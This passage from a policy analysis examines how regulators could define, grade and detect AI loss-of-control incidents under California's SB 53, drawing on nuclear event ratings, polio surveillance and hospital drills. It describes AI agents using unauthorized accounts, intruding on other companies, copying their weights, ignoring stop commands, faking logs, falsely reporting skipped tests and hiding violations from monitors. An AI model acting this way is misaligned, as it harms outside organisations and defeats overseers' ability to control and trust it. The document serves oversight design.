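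This practice covers only part of what raters would need in a disaster. A French official who rates a faulty valve uses the rules on weakened safeguards. In a major accident, the same official would have to estimate how much radioactive material was released and convert it into an equivalent amount of iodine-131, the isotope INES uses as its standard. None of the 8,551 French events reached the levels that depend on that calculation. Routine use keeps staff practised and forms and contacts up to date, but raters still need separate exercises in applying the rules for the highest levels.

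The Fukushima accident tested those rules. Japan had used INES since 1992. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and within hours its instruments stopped working. The IAEA later concluded that the failure of cooling alone justified level 3 from the first day. But there was no information about the reactor cores or the size of the release, so the true rating could have been anywhere from level 3 to level 7.

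On March 18, Japan announced a provisional level 5 rating. According to UN News' *Recent nuclear accident on par with Chernobyl, Japanese officials tell UN agency* (2011), this rating applied separately to each of three reactors, and a fourth was rated level 3. On April 12, a month after the accident began, the government raised the provisional rating to level 7. Japan's industry ministry explained the change in *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011). Two agencies had estimated the total release at 370,000 and 630,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 equivalent. Both estimates were above the level 7 threshold of several tens of thousands of terabecquerels.

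The late change probably mattered more for public trust than for safety, because the IAEA tells countries not to base evacuations or other emergency measures on an INES rating. In later guidance, the IAEA recommends announcing a minimum rating, such as "at least Level 3," when the facts are unclear. It also tells countries to combine the releases from all the reactors on a site.

AI regulators could let developers report a minimum grade for an incident and raise it later. A developer could do this if it knows its agents entered one outside company but has not finished checking its logs. Regulators could also require developers to grade the combined effect when hundreds of copies of a model take part in the same breach.

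### Criticism of the scale

Fukushima and Chernobyl have the same rating, although Fukushima released only about a tenth as much radioactive material by Japan's estimate. Smythe, in *Nuclear accidents*, called INES "not fit for purpose" and proposed a continuous scale with no upper limit. Its formula is:

M = log₁₀(20R)

R is the release in terabecquerels, so each whole step in magnitude means ten times as much material released. Smythe (2011), in *Appendix*, gives Chernobyl a magnitude of 8.0. Japan's April 2011 estimates would put Fukushima at about 7, a difference that INES does not show.

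*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) compared 72 INES ratings with the financial damage from the events. On average, damage rose by a factor of about 2.7 per level rather than ten. Damage at levels 3 and 4 was not statistically different, and Fukushima would have needed a rating of 10.6 to fit the trend. The comparison is somewhat unfair because INES does not measure financial damage, but the researchers also found inconsistencies between the ratings and the amount of radiation released.

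Some critics also distrust the people who assign the ratings. Wheatley and colleagues mention the complaint that governments or companies can use INES for public relations. Specialists quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *How can Fukushima crisis be rated as severe as Chernobyl?* think the criteria are so vague that each country can interpret them in its own way. The IAEA warns that operators feel pressure to choose a lower level when others treat the ratings as a measure of performance. It also warns that people can waste a lot of time arguing over whether an event is level 0 or level 1.

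These are good reasons not to treat an INES rating as a precise measurement. Smythe's scale is better for comparing large accidents, but it can't rate an event in which no radioactive material escaped, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Using it would exclude nearly all the small events that keep raters in practice. AI also has no equivalent of the terabecquerel, so an AI scale would have to depend on described levels and examples, at least at first.

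The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* already rates harm from AI incidents on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) in ten categories, such as physical harm and financial loss. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI incident classification* cautions that the same score in two categories does not mean equal harm. Because the scale measures harm that has already happened, a dangerous near miss can get a very low score. To work like INES, the scale would need separate levels for failed safeguards.

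### An illustrative definition of loss of control

Loss of control is a good worked example because SB 53 uses the term without defining it. Here the term means that an AI system acts outside the limits its developer or operator set, and they can't direct or stop it at the time.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by the safety organization Apollo Research, divides loss-of-control events into deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control, based on how many people an event affects, how badly, and how difficult it is to interrupt the harm. In the first hours, though, a developer may not know whether it has lost control. A definition of loss of control could handle this uncertainty as the smallpox definition does, by classing cases as suspected, probable or confirmed.

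The version below is only an illustration, and no agency uses it. It relies on two kinds of evidence.

**Evidence that the system exceeded its limits:**

- It used an account, tool or network connection that nobody had authorized it to use.
- It entered another organization's systems without permission.
- It copied its own weights or started unauthorized copies of itself.

**Evidence that people could not direct or stop it:**

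- It kept working after someone told it to stop.
- It disabled, avoided or misled the monitoring, for example by faking logs.
- It was running on machines that the developer could not shut down.

| Class | Evidence needed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | One item from either list that nobody has yet explained | The developer restricts the system, saves the logs and investigates. It tells the regulator only how many such cases it has each quarter. |
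| Probable | Reliable records of at least one item from each list, even if a person might have told the system to do it | The developer stops similar work and sends the regulator a short report within 72 hours. |
| Confirmed | Two independent sources, such as the developer's logs and the victim's, support both findings, or an outside investigator has verified them. Investigators have also ruled out human instructions as the cause. | The developer files a full report, and the regulator warns other developers. |

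None of the classes requires an injury. The regulator would grade severity separately, because a suspected loss of control can be far more dangerous than a confirmed one. If people may be in immediate danger, the developer should report a suspected case at once. Officials could drop a case if the records turned out to be wrong or the system had stayed within its limits.

The Hugging Face breach would have been at least a probable case, based on the public reports of faked logs and of agents running code on another company's servers.

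### Two hard cases

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a slow website. The agent finds a password in a shared folder, uses it to open a customer database, reads one table and fixes the problem. It damages nothing and doesn't try to hide what it did.

This is a suspected case, because nobody authorized the agent to use that account. The developer then checks whether people could have stopped the agent. If the monitoring recorded every step and the stop command worked, the developer records the event as a harmless breach of permissions, not a probable case. If the agent had also deleted the record of its login, the case would be probable, even though the customers would be no worse off.

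Incidents are harder to classify when nobody was watching the agent. Staff could have stopped the agent, but they did not learn about the breach until the next morning. The illustrative definition does not count inattention alone as a loss of control, because nearly every mistake by an unattended agent would then qualify. However, a developer could avoid probable cases by monitoring its agents badly, so a regulator would also have to set minimum standards for monitoring.

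The definition also depends on the limits the developer sets. An agent with permission to open every database can't exceed its permissions by opening one, so a careless developer could have fewer cases than a careful one. A regulator could partly fix this by setting a few limits for everyone, such as a ban on entering another organization's systems without its consent.

Suppose an intruder steals an employee's password and tells a company's model to attack three banks. The model is acting outside the developer's limits, and at first the developer can't stop it. This fits the literal definition of loss of control. But the model is following a person's orders, so the main failure is in the company's security, and better passwords might have prevented it.

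In the first hours, the two kinds of event could look identical, with strange logins, unexpected network traffic and perhaps altered logs. The case should therefore start as suspected or probable and lead to the same urgent response. If investigators later find the intruder's instructions, they can reclassify the event as misuse and keep the report on file. Similarly, Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria because officials can rarely establish it in time.

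Some events will belong in both categories. If the intruder names three banks and the model attacks a fourth on its own, or keeps attacking after the intruder tells it to stop, a human directed only part of the attack.

The incident in which an agent targeted a software maintainer shows another limit of the illustrative definition. Nobody identified the agent's operator, so nobody knows whether the agent exceeded its instructions or followed them exactly. Under the definition, the incident could remain a suspected case indefinitely.

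### Too many reports, or too few

A loose definition will produce many suspected cases, and staff who see harmless alerts all day may start to dismiss them. Sidhu and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as AI systems and their monitoring grow, because people still have to check the alerts.

The French nuclear system suggests a way to manage the volume of reports. According to ASNR, the power company EDF detects and analyzes several hundred anomalies a year at each reactor, but it has to report only the more important ones. All of France's nuclear installations together reported 1,246 significant events in 2025. Operators usually have two working days to report one and two months to send a fuller analysis. An AI regulator could likewise leave suspected cases with the developer and spend its time on probable ones. Developers would then decide which cases the regulator sees, so officials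 would need to inspect a sample of the rest.

Companies also have reasons not to look for incidents. A developer that improves its monitoring will probably find more of them, and may then appear less safe than a competitor that monitors less. Gomez and colleagues point out that for most kinds of AI incident, only developers can see the early signs, and they have the least incentive to report them. This is a strong argument for mandatory reporting, but requiring companies to report what they find can also discourage them from looking.

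Regulators can weaken that incentive by treating an honest report differently from a failure to report. ASNR says its system is not meant to identify or punish individuals, and warns against using the number of events as a measure of safety. Its predecessor, ASN, also encouraged operators to report incidents. Protection for honest reports should not cover reckless conduct, or a developer could escape blame for a disaster by reporting it on time.

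The definition of a critical safety incident also affects what employees can safely disclose. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California protects any employee who tells the authorities about a developer's failure to report such an incident, if the employee reasonably believes that the failure occurred. Except in cases of deception by a model, employees would generally have to wait for actual harm before this protection applied, although some safety staff can also report catastrophic risks. If the definition covered events that precede harm, more employees could speak up earlier. LawAI doubts that the state's fine for retaliation, at most $10,000 per violation, would deter a large developer, although an employee could also sue.

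Nobody yet knows how many reports a rule like the illustrative one would produce. If most were harmless breaches of permissions, a regulator could require stronger evidence for a probable case after a year or two. A definition that was too strict would be harder to correct, so starting with a fairly loose one is safer for early warnings of severe harm, provided that the first report is short and the first response is easy to reverse.

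## Telling a quiet period from a failure to notice

If a regulator adopts an incident definition and receives no reports for a year, there may have been no serious events, or developers may have failed to notice one, or noticed it and chosen not to report it. The regulator needs other evidence to tell these cases apart.

### What a year without reports can rule out

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a rule for complications they have never seen. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, and n is more than 30, its risk could still be as high as about 3/n. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out a risk of death much above 3%, but not a risk of 2%.

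This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the usual 95% confidence level. If each operation has a risk p of a complication, the chance of n operations without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

AI incidents have no fixed number of attempts, so the calculation uses time instead. If events occur at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−λt), which equals 5% when λ is about 3/t. One silent year is therefore compatible with up to three events a year. If only a share r of events reaches the regulator, the upper limit rises:

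λ = 3 / (r × t)

If developers report one event in five, a year with no reports is compatible with up to 15 events a year. Lowering that limit to one event per decade would take 30 years without a report if developers reported every event, and 150 years if they reported one in five.

The formula assumes that incidents occur independently and at a steady average rate, and that each has the same known chance, r, of reaching the regulator. These assumptions are doubtful for AI. One flawed model can cause a burst of incidents, and clustering makes a year without reports more likely at any given average rate, so the true limit could be well above three. New models also appear often, so last year's rate is a poor guide to next year's. The most serious problem is that nobody knows r, and if r is zero, a year without reports is consistent with any number of incidents.

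The upper limit is also not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that these limits look cautious but can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and recommends combining the zero count with other knowledge.

Suppose officials expect three serious events a year. They think it equally likely that their reporting system works, catching 80% of events, or is broken, catching 10%. The chance of a year with no reports is 9% if the system works and 74% if it is broken, so after such a year they should be about 89% confident that it is broken. But if they had expected only one event per century, a year with no reports would have been almost certain either way, and the odds would have stayed about even. The absence of reports of a very rare event is therefore almost no evidence about whether the system would catch one, so officials have to test it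 on something more common.

### How polio officials check that they would notice a case

Polio is hard to notice. Only about one in 200 wild-virus infections in people without immunity causes paralysis, according to WHO's *Global guidance for conducting acute flaccid paralysis (AFP) surveillance* (2026). Other conditions, such as Guillain-Barré syndrome, cause similar paralysis. A country that waited for doctors to diagnose polio could therefore miss an outbreak.

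Countries therefore count cases of acute flaccid paralysis, whatever the cause. The definition covers any child under 15 with sudden floppy paralysis or muscle weakness, and a patient of any age if a doctor suspects polio. Laboratories then test the patients' stool for poliovirus, and nearly all of them turn out to have something else. The Pan American Health Organization's *Global Surveillance Indicators* (2026) lists 12,279 reports of paralysis in WHO's Eastern Mediterranean Region between January 1 and June 9, 2026, compared with seven cases of wild polio and six from outbreaks of virus that had evolved from a vaccine.

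Other diseases keep paralyzing children whether or not polio is present, so a working system should always find some cases. WHO sets a minimum number of non-polio cases that a country should find each year for every 100,000 children under 15:

- one where polio is not circulating
- two in countries at risk, and throughout some WHO regions
- three where polio is endemic or an outbreak is under way

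If a district reports too few cases, officials conclude that it is missing cases, not that it is free of polio. WHO calls an area "silent" if it should have reported at least one case but reported none, usually over six to 12 months or more. Officials then alert the local team, review its work and, if necessary, search hospitals for patients it missed.

This check works only in areas with enough children. The median district in the Republic of the Congo has about 42,000 children under 15, according to *New analytic approaches for analyzing and presenting polio surveillance data* (VanderEnde, Voorman and colleagues, 2020). At two cases per 100,000, such a district would have a 43% chance of recording no cases in a year even if its staff missed nobody. The researchers merged neighboring districts until each group had more than 200,000 children, which cuts that chance to about 2%. The share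 of the country's population living in areas that met WHO's main targets then rose from 25% to 57%. But averages over very large areas can hide local gaps. Every province in the Democratic Republic of the Congo met the target of two cases per 100,000, while some groups of districts within them fell well short.

Rates can also be compared only if everyone counts the same thing. UKHSA's *Analysis of acute flaccid paralysis and myelitis* (2026) reports only 0.08 cases per 100,000 children in England in 2025, but that figure leaves out paralysis with a non-infectious cause. It therefore can't be compared with WHO's minimum, and it doesn't show that English doctors miss most cases.

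### Zero reports, specimens and suspicious data

Hospitals and clinics must also send a regular report, usually weekly, even if they have seen no paralysis. Otherwise, officials couldn't tell a hospital with no cases from one where nobody had filled in the form. WHO also values these zero reports because paralysis is rare enough that staff may forget to look for it. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Global Polio Surveillance Action Plan 2025–2026* (2025) sets a target of at least 80% of sites reporting, and the same share reporting on time.

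A busy clerk can report zero cases without checking. Surveillance officers therefore visit the most important hospitals every week and search the patient registers for symptoms instead of relying on diagnoses. If they find a patient whom nobody reported, they investigate the case and ask why the staff missed it.

Polio surveillance has to test patients for the virus as well as find them. WHO wants at least 80% of patients to provide two stool specimens, taken at least 24 hours apart and within 14 days of the start of paralysis, when laboratories are most likely to detect the virus. If the specimens are inadequate and experts can't exclude polio, they can classify the case as "polio-compatible" instead of confirming or discarding it. WHO treats each such case as a failure of surveillance. AI regulators could use a similar class for events that investigators can't resolve because the developer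 didn't keep the logs.

Targets also tempt people to improve the numbers instead of the work. VanderEnde and colleagues looked for data that seemed too good, such as countries where almost no specimens were late. Among 16 countries that did well on the standard measures, ten had at least one suspicious pattern and four had three. These patterns do not prove falsification, but field reviewers in Nigeria had been unable to verify some of the reported cases and dates.

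Even this system misses a good deal. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative counted about 60 "orphan" viruses a year in 2022 and 2023. These polioviruses differ so much genetically from their original vaccine strain that they must have spread unnoticed for at least a year and a half. WHO also reports that surveillance has deteriorated, particularly in countries long free of polio. Officials can at least see the decline, because they have a number that should not fall if surveillance is working.

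### What each method could see in New York

In June 2022, a young adult in Rockland County, New York, went to a hospital with fever, a stiff neck and weak legs. Doctors suspected acute flaccid myelitis, a rare spinal condition that the United States monitors nationally, and reported the case. *Public Health Response to a Case of Paralytic Poliomyelitis* (Link-Gelles, Lutterloh and colleagues, 2022) reports that tests of the patient's throat, nose and spinal fluid found no virus, but stool specimens from days 11 and 12 of the illness contained type 2 poliovirus descended from a vaccine strain.

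Health officials then tested sewage samples that the state had already collected to monitor COVID-19. They found related virus in samples taken as early as 25 days before the patient fell ill. *Wastewater Testing and Detection of Poliovirus Type 2* (Ryerson, Lang and colleagues, 2022) later reported positive results in 89 of 1,076 samples and evidence of sustained spread in at least five counties.

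| Method | What it showed | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of paralysis | One patient with a suspicious illness | Infections without paralysis; type 2 virus paralyzes only about one in 1,900 unvaccinated people it infects |
| Stool tests | The cause, and genetic changes suggesting up to a year of spread | Where the virus had been spreading |
| Sewage tests | Virus in the community before the patient fell ill, and in several counties | How many people were infected, or whether the virus had reached homes without sewers |

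Weekly zero reports from hospitals would not have given an earlier warning. In May, a hospital could have truthfully reported no paralysis while the virus was already spreading nearby. The patient was also an adult, so the case would not have counted toward WHO's minimum rate for children.

The sewage samples could have revealed polio earlier, but nobody tested them for it until a patient had been diagnosed. AI developers can also have evidence of an incident in their logs that they haven't looked for. Anthropic found its models' three intrusions only when it reviewed old records after OpenAI's disclosure.

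The polio program also checks its sewage testing by looking for enteroviruses, a group that includes polio and many common, mostly harmless viruses. It expects to find some in at least half of the samples from each site. If samples keep coming back with none, the site or the laboratory probably has a problem. Even when a site passes this check, a negative polio result doesn't prove that the community is free of polio. Ryerson and colleagues add that many US sewer systems serve more than a million people, far above WHO's recommended maximum of 300,000 for a sampling site, which can make results less reliable.

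### What California collects now

SB 53 has no zero reporting, so a company that has had no incidents doesn't have to say so. The closest requirement is that large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. According to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, Cal OES's page on the law, they must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The Office should notice if a summary doesn't arrive, but the summaries cover risks rather than incidents that have happened.

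The Office's online portal also takes reports from the public, so a victim or a researcher can report something a developer missed or kept quiet about. But the portal is for critical safety incidents, so an intrusion that hurt nobody may not qualify, whoever reports it. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that developers must also set up internal channels for staff to raise safety concerns. It adds that a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to report an incident, which gives developers a reason to report the incidents they find but not to look harder for them.

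The Office's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If it lists no incidents, there are several possible explanations:

- No critical safety incident occurred.
- Serious events occurred but did not meet the definition.
- A developer did not notice an incident.
- A developer noticed an incident but did not report it.
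- A member of the public reported an incident, but the Office did not review it. The annual report covers only incidents that the Office has reviewed.
- The Office left out information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as the law requires.

Readers of an empty report would already know that the second explanation was at least partly true. The Office decided that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the governor's November announcement of proposed changes referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. The Office could still count no incidents for that year.

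Readers of an empty report would therefore learn more about the definition than about the safety of AI. Even with a perfect definition and perfect reporting, a year with no critical safety incidents would, by the rule of three, be consistent with an average of up to three a year. The Office could make a zero more informative by also publishing how many developers the law covers, how many sent their risk summaries on time, how many public reports it received, and how many events it examined and rejected. None of these figures would need to identify a company.

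### What exists only as a proposal

In August 2026, OpenAI proposed that SB 53 require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Developers already have a duty to report incidents, and this would also require them to look for incidents. In September, Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The November recommendations include wider incident reporting and independent safety testing, but none of these proposals is law yet.

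For a real equivalent of zero reporting, an executive could sign a statement each quarter that the company had found no reportable incident. The statement should also include how much of its agents' activity the company had monitored and how many alerts its staff had reviewed. A regulator would learn much more from "No incidents in 40 million monitored tasks, after 900 reviewed alerts" than from "no incidents." An executive would also find the more detailed statement harder to sign without checking.

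Outside channels would still matter, because monitors miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI did. Several public databases already collect incidents from news stories, and Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository accept submissions from anyone.

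Comparing two channels can give a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed. Suppose a company's monitors record 60 minor incidents in a year, outsiders report 40, and 20 are on both lists. The monitors caught half of the incidents that outsiders reported. If they caught half of all incidents, there were about 120, and 40 of them appeared on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because conspicuous incidents tend to end up on both lists. The share missed may also be different for serious incidents, which may be easier or harder to detect than minor ones. But even a rough estimate would be better than assuming that nothing was missed.

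### Looking for an AI equivalent of paralysis

To copy the main polio indicator, a regulator would need a common, harmless event that any working monitoring system should record. One candidate is an agent's attempt to open a file or website it has no permission to use. If most developers recorded about 20 blocked attempts per million tasks, a company that ran five million tasks should find about 100. If it found only two, the regulator would have reason to inspect the company's monitoring.

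The event also has to be detected through the same steps as a serious one. Children with Guillain-Barré syndrome go to the same hospitals as children with polio, and their specimens go to the same laboratories. A blocked attempt to open a file may show that the access controls work without showing that anyone would notice an agent misleading its developer. A closer match might be an agent that claims to have run a software test it skipped. The false claim usually does little harm, but a monitor has to compare the agent's words with its actions to catch it.

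Counting alerts would not be enough either. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert in June 2026, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue. As with the specimen target, regulators could measure the share of alerts for which the company kept complete logs and a person finished an investigation within a few days.

The comparison with polio doesn't hold for the background rate. The true rate of non-polio paralysis varies somewhat from place to place, as VanderEnde and colleagues acknowledge, but a health ministry can do little to change it. An AI developer can change its equivalent in a week by releasing a new model, giving agents wider permissions or replacing the monitor. A lower count could mean that the agents behave better or that nobody is catching their misbehavior. A fixed minimum count would penalize a company for making its agents safer, and could soon be out of date for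 every company.

Dividing the count by the number of tasks adjusts for growth in use, but not for changes in the models or monitors. A company could separate the effects of those changes by keeping a sample of old logs and running both the old and new monitors on logs from both periods. Suppose it recorded 50 unauthorized attempts per million tasks in spring and ten in autumn, after changing both its model and its monitor. If the old monitor also finds about ten per million in the autumn logs, the new model is probably better behaved, but if it finds 50, the new monitor is missing most of the attempts. The company would have to store detailed logs to make this comparison, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that this raises privacy concerns when the logs contain users' data.

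Regulators would also have few companies to compare. VanderEnde and colleagues could look for odd patterns across 49 countries, but only a few developers build frontier models, and their products and monitoring differ.

A more basic difference is that poliovirus doesn't react to surveillance, whereas a model that can deceive its developer might break small rules openly and hide serious violations. Detecting the expected number of small violations would therefore not prove that the monitor could catch serious ones. This makes a natural background rate useful mainly for finding monitoring that has plainly failed. To measure how much a working monitor misses, developers have to plant violations, including well-hidden ones, and count how many it catches.

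## Keeping a definition in working order with scenarios and drills

Even when a monitor catches planted violations, someone still has to read each alert and decide whether the event meets the definition. People often fail to recognize things they rarely see, so agencies can test their staff with invented cases, from short written scenarios to actors who walk into a hospital with fake symptoms. These tests can also expose a badly written definition before anyone has to apply it to a real case.

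### Why people miss rare things

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search artificial images of baggage for a target. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the volunteers missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of the images contained one as when 50% did.

Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. They have also found it in people looking for a letter T among Ls, and in trained radiologists and airport security officers. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* adds that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare. In laboratory searches where at most 10% of images contain a target, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Real targets can be much rarer. Breast screening in North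 America involves three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

People may miss rare targets for several reasons. Someone who has seen hundreds of empty images may get into the habit of answering "absent" too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed most misses to lapses of attention. People may also demand stronger evidence for something they consider unlikely.

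Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies for the effect, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. The only one that helped was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people learned whether their answers were right. The bursts also increased false alarms.

Airports use a similar method. Software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener whether they caught the fake. Screeners therefore see threats far more often than passengers carry them, and managers learn how many each screener misses. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted targets to a breast-screening task did not improve sensitivity over screening the images twice.

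Targets may also be easier to miss when they are described broadly. In one small experiment in *How did I miss that?*, people searched for specific targets and for anything in a broader category. When the broad-category targets were the rarer kind, people missed 37.5% of them, compared with 5% of the specific ones. By analogy, staff at an AI company may be more likely to overlook "any other serious loss of control" than "the model copied its own weights."

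People in these experiments search pictures quickly, whereas someone investigating an AI incident may have days to study the evidence. The effect is most likely to matter when staff first screen alerts, because they may have to clear hundreds in a shift.

### Written scenarios

The cheapest test of a definition is to give many people the same short descriptions and ask each of them to apply it alone.

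Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, used scenarios to test the four questions in the International Health Regulations. Between November 2009 and January 2010, 142 national focal points, the offices that governments designate to deal with WHO, responded. Each read ten invented events, answered the four questions about each, and decided whether the regulations required a notification. Seven experts did the same, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if at least five experts gave it.

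Between 76% and 91% of the focal points gave the right answer on the five events that the experts considered notifiable, but only 42% to 60% did on the four that the experts considered not notifiable. The experts could not agree on the tenth event, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people.

One of the ten events was a case of wild polio, which is always notifiable. No event got more than 91% agreement, so at least 9% of the focal points failed to recognize the case as notifiable. This is a training problem that clearer criteria would not fix.

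Other disagreements did come from the wording. On ten occasions, fewer than 60% of focal points gave the same answer to one of the four questions, and five of these were about whether there was a "significant risk of international spread." Focal points also disagreed about whether a moderate rise in dengue was "serious," because the regulations give no number. In another event, some considered bacteria that resisted every antibiotic "unusual or unexpected," but resistance is increasing, so others could reasonably have expected it.

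Two "yes" answers were supposed to make an event notifiable, but 64% of the focal points broke this rule at least once. If they had always followed it, they would have flagged more of the events the experts considered not notifiable, without catching significantly more of the events the experts considered notifiable. The focal points were partly making up for a loose definition with their own judgment. The researchers could see this only because they had asked about each criterion separately.

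An agency can also use real events whose outcomes it knows. In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2012), Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues had an investigator apply the four questions to 175 past events, using only what people knew at the time. Three experts then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The investigator would have reported 44 of the 46 events of international concern, but also 80 of the other 129. The investigator and the experts agreed about travel and trade restrictions for 96% of the events, international spread for 81%, and seriousness for only 50%.

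In one study, focal points disagreed most often about the risk of spread, while in the other, seriousness was the hardest to predict. Agencies need both kinds of test, because people can apply a phrase in a definition consistently and still pick out the wrong events.

Haustein and colleagues recommended clearer terms and more worked examples. *Detection of events of public health importance under the international health regulations*, by MacDonald, Aavitsland and colleagues, notes that WHO kept the four questions but issued guidance with 16 case scenarios. Their review of the research found that doctors often fail to report diseases because they don't know what they have to report. Worked examples are an easy way to show doctors which cases to report.

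### Laboratory proficiency samples

When a definition depends on a laboratory test, an agency has to check the laboratories too. In a proficiency test, a reference laboratory sends other laboratories coded samples, some positive and some negative, and they report what they find. A missed positive may mean that a test no longer detects a current strain. A false positive can reveal contamination, which is one possible cause of false mpox results.

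A laboratory that identifies all ten positive samples in a proficiency test could still be missing up to about a quarter of positives, at the usual 95% confidence level. Staff may also take extra care with a sample they recognize as a test. Proficiency tests don't measure whether a doctor would have suspected the disease and sent a specimen.

An AI regulator could similarly send the same package of logs to incident teams at several companies, with an unauthorized login and a few altered records hidden among thousands of ordinary events. If some teams didn't find the evidence, they would need better tools or training. If every team found it but they classified the case differently, the problem would probably be the definition.

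### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes an unfolding crisis to the people who would handle it, and they talk through what they would do. The facilitator can release the facts gradually, and lawyers, engineers and managers have to agree on one decision. The exercise can show whether an organization would apply a definition correctly and in time.

Some companies already use these exercises to practice deciding what to report. In *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, Hurley quotes Howard Foard, who directs exercises at the technology company Booz Allen. Foard says one good reason to hold an exercise is that a client needs to understand "materiality" in incident reporting, meaning whether an incident is important enough to investors that the company must disclose it.

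A facilitator could test a definition by pausing the scenario several times and asking whether the company has to file a report yet. If the lawyers would file after six hours and the engineers would wait three days, they can settle that disagreement before a real incident.

Other exercises test whether a report would reach the people it is meant for. Li and Li (2019), in *Public health event communication under the International Health Regulations (2005)*, write that regular exercises such as IHR Exercise Crystal are important for testing and strengthening communication between WHO and countries in the Western Pacific. Both authors worked for WHO, so this isn't an independent assessment. Good communication also helps only after someone has decided an event is worth reporting.

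### Unannounced drills

People at a tabletop exercise know that something serious is about to happen. An unannounced drill takes away that clue.

Between December 2015 and May 2016, actors walked into 49 New York City emergency departments and complained of a recent fever. Some also described breathing problems and a trip to the Middle East, which suggested MERS, a dangerous respiratory disease. Others had a fake rash and said they had been to Europe, which suggested measles. Only one or two hospital employees knew about each drill. A hospital passed if its staff gave the actor a mask and isolated them.

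Foote, Styles and Quinn (2017) report in *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* that staff passed 78% of the 95 drills, but 39% of the hospitals failed at least one. Staff masked and isolated the actor playing the patient 88% of the time when they asked about travel, and 21% of the time when they didn't. Asking may not explain the whole difference, since staff who remember to ask may be more careful in general.

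According to several drill reports, staff were unsure whether travel to Europe counted as a risk. A hospital could fix that by keeping an up-to-date list of the places and diseases that matter.

The median times in these drills were 1.5 minutes to masking and 8.5 minutes to isolation. The researchers set targets of one minute and ten minutes for future drills. The program also produced a toolkit so other hospitals could run their own.

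Health centers did better in a similar program. *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases* (Ali and Williams, 2019) reports that staff at 41 community health centers passed 49 of 50 drills in screening the actor. But the standard was lower, because staff could pass by either providing a mask or referring the actor to the medical team.

Drills in 2026 tested a threat that did not involve travel. *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness* (Kyaw, Foote and colleagues, 2026) describes 73 drills in New York, New Jersey and the US Virgin Islands. The actors played patients who had a cough and pink eye, reported a fever, and had tried to rescue a sick duck in Central Park, all of which suggested avian influenza. Staff asked about travel on arrival in 80% of the drills but about contact with sick animals in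 only 10%, so the screening questions were better suited to earlier threats.

Better questions would not have solved the whole problem. The actors had instructions to tell the doctor about the duck even if nobody asked, but staff identified them as at risk of avian influenza in only 45 of 71 drills. Staff notified the health department in 35 of the 71, though some might have called later, because a drill could end after the first examination.

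The table compares the emergency departments in the two sets of drills.

| | 2015–2016 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of drills | 95 | 42 |
| Staff asked about travel | 85% | 83% |
| Staff gave the actor a mask | 88% | 86% |
| Staff isolated the actor | 80% | 57% |
| Staff did both | 78% | 55% |
| Median time to isolation, when it happened | 8.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |

These figures show no improvement over ten years. They don't prove a decline either, because the later drills covered a wider area and the avian influenza scenario may have been harder.

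### Have AI exercises tested the reporting criteria?

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has run two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents with companies and other governments. The first, in June 2024, lasted four hours and simulated a cybersecurity incident involving an AI system, according to CISA. The second tested a draft playbook for working together on such incidents. The objectives in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* concern information sharing, response procedures and improvements to plans. None was to check whether participants agreed on which events count as incidents.

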